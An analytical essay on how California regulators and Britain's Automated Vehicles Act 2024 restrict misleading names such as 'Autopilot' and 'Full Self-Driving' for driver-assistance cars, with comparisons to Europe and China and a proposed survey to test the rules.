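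Two other defences had little to do with what buyers believed. Tesla pointed out that the department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 without objecting, and claimed to have relied on this "implicit approval". It also argued that California's rules restricted truthful speech that the US Constitution protects. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla raised both in December 2023, more than a year after the department served its accusation.

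After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative law judge found that both names were misleading and broke state law. The department had to prove its charges, but not that any customer had been fooled. The judge wrote that its authority "does not depend on evidence that any particular advertising actually has deceived" anyone (quoted in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*).

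The question is then how a reasonable buyer would understand the words. The ordinary meaning of "Full Self-Driving Capability" nearly answers it. "Autopilot" is harder because aircraft crews have to monitor an autopilot, but the surveys of system names suggest that many car buyers don't understand the word that way.

Tesla complained afterwards that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because a driver who overestimates her car may not find out until it fails. Several customers had also sued Tesla elsewhere after paying $8,000 to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving. Still, a regulator who judges what people believe only from the wording of the marketing can be wrong, and a survey of a few hundred buyers would be a cheap way to check.

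### A penalty that Tesla avoided

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, because Tesla had given no reason to expect that it would otherwise change the name "Autopilot". On 16 December 2025 the department adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep its licences. The department also accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a name Tesla had adopted during the case.

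Tesla complied and sued the California DMV at almost the same time. Its complaint, dated 13 February, objected to the label "false advertiser", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. ArcaMax reports that Tesla wants to regain the right to use both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving capability". The finding may matter to Tesla even if it never uses the names again, because customers suing over the same claims could cite it.

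The threat of suspension changed Tesla's marketing, but slowly. Tesla kept using "Autopilot" in its California marketing for more than four years after the department began investigating in May 2021. The department had asked for restitution for buyers where the law allowed it, but the penalties it announced included none. The order also came too late for existing owners, who have known their system as Autopilot for years.

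If the only penalty a company risks for a misleading name is an order to stop using it, the company can expect to profit from the name until the order comes. In the earlier hypothetical example, the flattering description earned the company $102,000 more per thousand shoppers than the frank one, after subtracting its share of crash losses. If regulators punish one such company in ten, the penalty must exceed $1.02 million per thousand shoppers to make the frank description more profitable.

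Suspending a carmaker's licence could cost it a lot, but it is a clumsy way to punish an advertisement. Tesla had warned that limits on making or selling its cars would hurt the economy of a state where it employs more than 33,000 people, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. A regulator may hesitate to impose a penalty that also harms factory workers, and companies can count on that hesitation. A fine proportional to sales would be easier to impose.

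### Britain's two offences

Britain's rules depend less on how a judge interprets each name. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created two offences that take effect on 7 January 2027. Section 78 lets the government reserve certain words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved word to promote or supply any other vehicle to people who might drive it.

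The UK government has reserved eight terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Variants such as "drives itself" are also reserved. "Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle, so a company can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking". The period for objections ended on 17 October, so the regulations have cleared Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026).

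Section 79 goes beyond the list and prohibits any commercial communication that is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". A picture alone can break this rule. CCAV gives the example of an advertisement showing an unauthorised car operating with no driver, and says this would be an offence even if the advertisement were for insurance.

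British consumer law offers a third route against the same advertisement. The table compares these rules with California's.

| Rule | What it prohibits | What the authority has to show | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's licensing rules | Untrue or misleading advertising | The statement was misleading, whether or not it deceived anyone | Suspension or loss of licence, and restitution |
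| Section 78 | Eight terms, for unauthorised vehicles | A business used the term to promote such a vehicle to possible drivers | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both |
| Section 79 | Any message likely to cause confusion about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself | Confusion was likely | The same as for section 78 |
| British consumer law | False or misleading information | The information was false or misleading, which the consumer regulator can decide without a court | A fine of up to 10 per cent of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater |

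Parliament and ministers chose the terms that section 78 reserves, so the authority does not have to show what a reasonable buyer would think. Once it has shown that a business used a reserved term, the business has to prove a defence. The business could show, for example, that the term had nothing to do with automation, as in "self-drive van hire", or that it aimed the advertisement abroad and took care to keep it from misleading British drivers. A newspaper that unknowingly printed somebody else's illegal advertisement also has a defence. A carmaker that used a reserved term in a British advertisement by mistake has no defence, however careful it was. Under section 79, where the boundary is less clear, taking all reasonable precautions is a defence.

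A company can't defend itself under section 79 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 by showing that its car drives well, because the Act requires courts to assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally. In California, by contrast, Tesla could have satisfied the Department of Motor Vehicles by releasing software that made its cars autonomous, if it had such software.

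Prison sentences will probably be rare. Morgan Lewis expects agencies within the transport department to enforce the rules, and they can accept a promise from the company or ask a court to stop the advertisement and order a correction. But managers have a personal reason to check their advertisements, since they also commit the offence if it results from their neglect. The large fine under consumer law may worry companies more, since 10 per cent of turnover would be £2 billion for a carmaker with a turnover of £20 billion.

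### "Full Self-Driving", "Autopilot" and "robotaxi" under British law

The Act contains no exception for brand names. From 7 January, a company that promoted a driver assistance system in Britain as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would be using a reserved term, despite the word in brackets. Law firms describe the scope of the restriction slightly differently. Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face 'self-driving' marketing restrictions in Britain* treats all eight terms as restricted when they describe the vehicle as a whole or its overall driving ability. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) applies that condition only to "automated" and "autonomous". Tesla's name would be restricted on either reading, because it describes how the whole car drives. Simmons & Simmons also advise companies to check model names and the text on the car's screens.

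Tesla's argument about future capability wouldn't work in Britain either. According to CCAV, a company would break the law if it sold software with "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval". It could also commit an offence by truthfully stating in a television advertisement that it had applied for permission to let the car drive itself. CCAV reasons that viewers don't take in the exact meaning of every sentence and may remember only that the car had something to do with self-driving.

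This is stricter than the voluntary principles that the British motor industry agreed earlier. According to GarageWire, those principles allowed a company to keep a feature's name from misleading people by adding words, for example to make clear that the driver must stay in control. The survey by Moss and colleagues suggests why the government might have lost faith in that approach. Adding "(Supervised)" made people's mistakes less dangerous but did not reduce the number of people who were wrong.

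"Autopilot" isn't on the list. ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, argued during the consultation that terms like it had already led drivers to overestimate their cars. CCAV thought a company might use the name without misleading anyone, depending on the rest of its marketing, so prosecutors would have to rely on section 79. California forced Tesla to drop "Autopilot" but accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", whereas Britain's list restricts the second name but not the first.

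The government also left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to section 79, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), and may reserve more terms later. Whether an advertisement is allowed depends on who it is for. CCAV does not count taxi passengers as end-users, because they don't control the vehicle, so a company can advertise a "self-driving trial" to them even while a trained safety driver sits in front. The company would risk prosecution if it told car owners that the same software would turn their cars into robotaxis. This distinction is sensible because a passenger who believes the car needs no help can't cause a crash by looking at her phone.

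### New names in Europe and China

A Munich court banned some of Tesla's marketing terms in 2020, but a later ruling overturned the ban (CleanTechnica, *Autopilot & Full Self Driving*, 2022). In April 2026, the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. German authorities then objected to the name, and in October Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving across Europe. One country's objection can affect buyers in many others because a carmaker has good reasons to use a single name across a region.

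Chinese regulators have gone further in restricting wording. In February 2025 the industry ministry prohibited companies from naming or marketing driver assistance in ways that suggested it was autonomous. On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 using a mode called Navigation on Autopilot crashed, killing three students. The ministry issued stricter guidance on 16 April, which CCAV describes as ruling out the terms "autonomous driving", "smart driving" and "intelligent driving" in advertisements for driver assistance.

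Companies responded quickly. Xiaomi renamed its Pilot Pro system Assisted Driving Pro and replaced "autonomous driving" with "assisted driving" on its website. Salespeople at other carmakers began stressing that drivers must supervise the car. Public anger after the crash may have influenced the companies as much as the ministry did. CCAV doesn't report whether their customers understood the systems any better.

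CCAV presents the Xiaomi crash as an example of the harm driver confusion can cause, but offers no evidence about what the driver believed. As with the American crashes, the name of the mode may not have contributed to the crash.

### How a reserved word can become informative

Barring sellers from calling a Level 2 car "self-driving" gives buyers one less reason to think they can look away from the road. That benefit is modest if buyers hear the same claim from friends, but reserving the term for cars that do drive themselves can also help buyers identify those cars.

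Suppose that for every car on the market that can drive itself, there are 100 with only driver assistance. If the makers of the self-driving car and of 20 of the others all call their cars self-driving, a buyer who hears the term should give it a one in 21 chance of being true. If the law stops 19 of the 20 false claims, the chance rises to one in two. If it stops all 20, the buyer can rely on the term.

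Companies developing real self-driving cars benefit from this, which may help explain why they supported the British rules. Insurers and road-safety groups also supported them, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the minister's letter. That support is stronger evidence that the industry can tolerate the restrictions than that they work.

Even if a reserved term is always used correctly, drivers can learn little from it about what a particular car can do. ITS UK (2025), a transport-technology association, noted in its consultation response that two vehicles could share a reserved term even if one was far more limited than the other. One car might drive itself only in motorway jams and another almost anywhere in a city. A buyer of the first who remembers only that it is "self-driving" may stop watching the road in town, where she is still the driver. ITS UK suggested keeping phrases such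 as "fully self-driving" for vehicles that people can't drive manually. The government could do something similar under section 78, which allows it to reserve a term for particular kinds of authorised vehicle.

### Words that people still misunderstand

The surveys found that plain terms such as "cruise control", "assist" and "a driverless car" can also confuse people. Reserving "driverless" for vehicles that need no driver will make the word accurate, but people won't learn what it means from that restriction alone.

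If every company moves to "assisted driving", the name will also stop distinguishing a system that only keeps its lane from one that turns left across traffic. That seems acceptable, since both systems require the driver to watch the road.

It would help if authorities put as much effort into explaining permitted terms as into banning others. British government research found that drivers understood the Highway Code's explanation of driver assistance when they read it closely, but they rarely consult the Code. A sentence next to the feature's name, such as "you must watch the road at all times", would reach more drivers.

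### What a list of words misses

Under the British rules, the AutonoDrive slogan would break section 78 because it called a Level 2 system "self-driving". If the company deleted that word, prosecutors might still use section 79 against the photograph of the driver with her hands behind her head. But they would have to show that the photograph was likely to confuse people about whether the car could drive itself, and nearly all the drivers who received the AutonoDrive materials knew they had to watch the road.

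Their mistakes were mostly about capabilities. Section 79 does not clearly cover such mistakes, because a driver can make them while knowing that the car needs supervision. Nor does it clearly cover a claim that driver assistance works in all weather. Consumer law is better suited to these cases because it applies to any false or misleading information, but someone would have to test the car in fog before they could call the all-weather claim false.

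Forecasts by executives are harder still to control. Elon Musk's forecast to shareholders about unsupervised driving contained none of Britain's eight terms. Section 79 covers what a vehicle can do now, so a prediction might fall outside it. According to CCAV, the offences also don't apply to communications between developers and investors, although buyers can watch shareholder meetings online too. A social media post would be easier to prosecute, because the Act applies to statements made anywhere in the world if drivers in Britain are likely to see them, but it is unclear whether a British agency would prosecute the head of a foreign carmaker.

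Regulators could reduce the problem by judging the whole impression a company creates, as CCAV proposes to do for names like "Autopilot". They could then treat a chief executive's posts as part of the context in which buyers read the name. But this would also make the law less predictable, and the purpose of a list is to make it predictable.

### The cost of restricting speech

Tesla's constitutional argument was self-serving, but restrictions on words sometimes prevent people from saying true and useful things. A British company that has applied for authorisation can't mention self-driving in a television advertisement for the car, even though a buyer might want to know that the car could later drive itself. Without that information, she may choose a different car or pay for an upgrade she could have avoided.

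Read literally, section 78 could apply to a warning. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term in connection with promoting an unauthorised vehicle, and the sentence "this car is not self-driving" contains one. So does Tesla's Californian disclaimer that its features don't make the vehicle autonomous. Prosecuting anyone for this would be absurd and seems very unlikely, but a cautious lawyer might still delete the sentence from a brochure. The government is considering further guidance on these offences, which could state that truthful denials are not offences. Meanwhile, companies can tell buyers that they must watch the road, which is clearer than a denial.

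These drawbacks look small next to the benefit of a word buyers can rely on, but they would grow if governments kept adding vague terms to the restricted list. China, for example, has restricted "intelligent driving", which could exaggerate what a car can do or accurately describe software that plans a smoother route. A company that can't use ordinary language to explain its product may tell buyers less about it.

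### Testing whether the British rules work

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what drivers believed before and after any of these restrictions. In Britain it is still too early, and the earlier surveys of whether people think cars can already drive themselves make a poor baseline because their questions differed. A 2023 government survey of 4,027 people, which CCAV also cites, asked instead whether a vehicle could legally drive itself, and 26 per cent said yes while half were unsure.

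Researchers could avoid this by repeating the 2025 questions word for word just before the rules start and again a year later. In 2025, 12 per cent of 2,186 people thought that Full Self-Driving needed no attention from the driver. With two simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the change would be about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 2,186) ≈ 0.019

or two percentage points. Two such surveys could therefore detect a fall from 12 to 9 per cent, though weighting the answers would make them somewhat less precise.

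Researchers should also ask about names that the list doesn't cover. If people became more accurate about both "Full Self-Driving" and "Autopilot", news coverage or experience with the cars might explain it. An improvement for the restricted name alone would be better evidence that the law worked. They would need to question recent buyers separately, because most of the public has never shopped for one of these cars and may remember the old name for years after companies stop using it.
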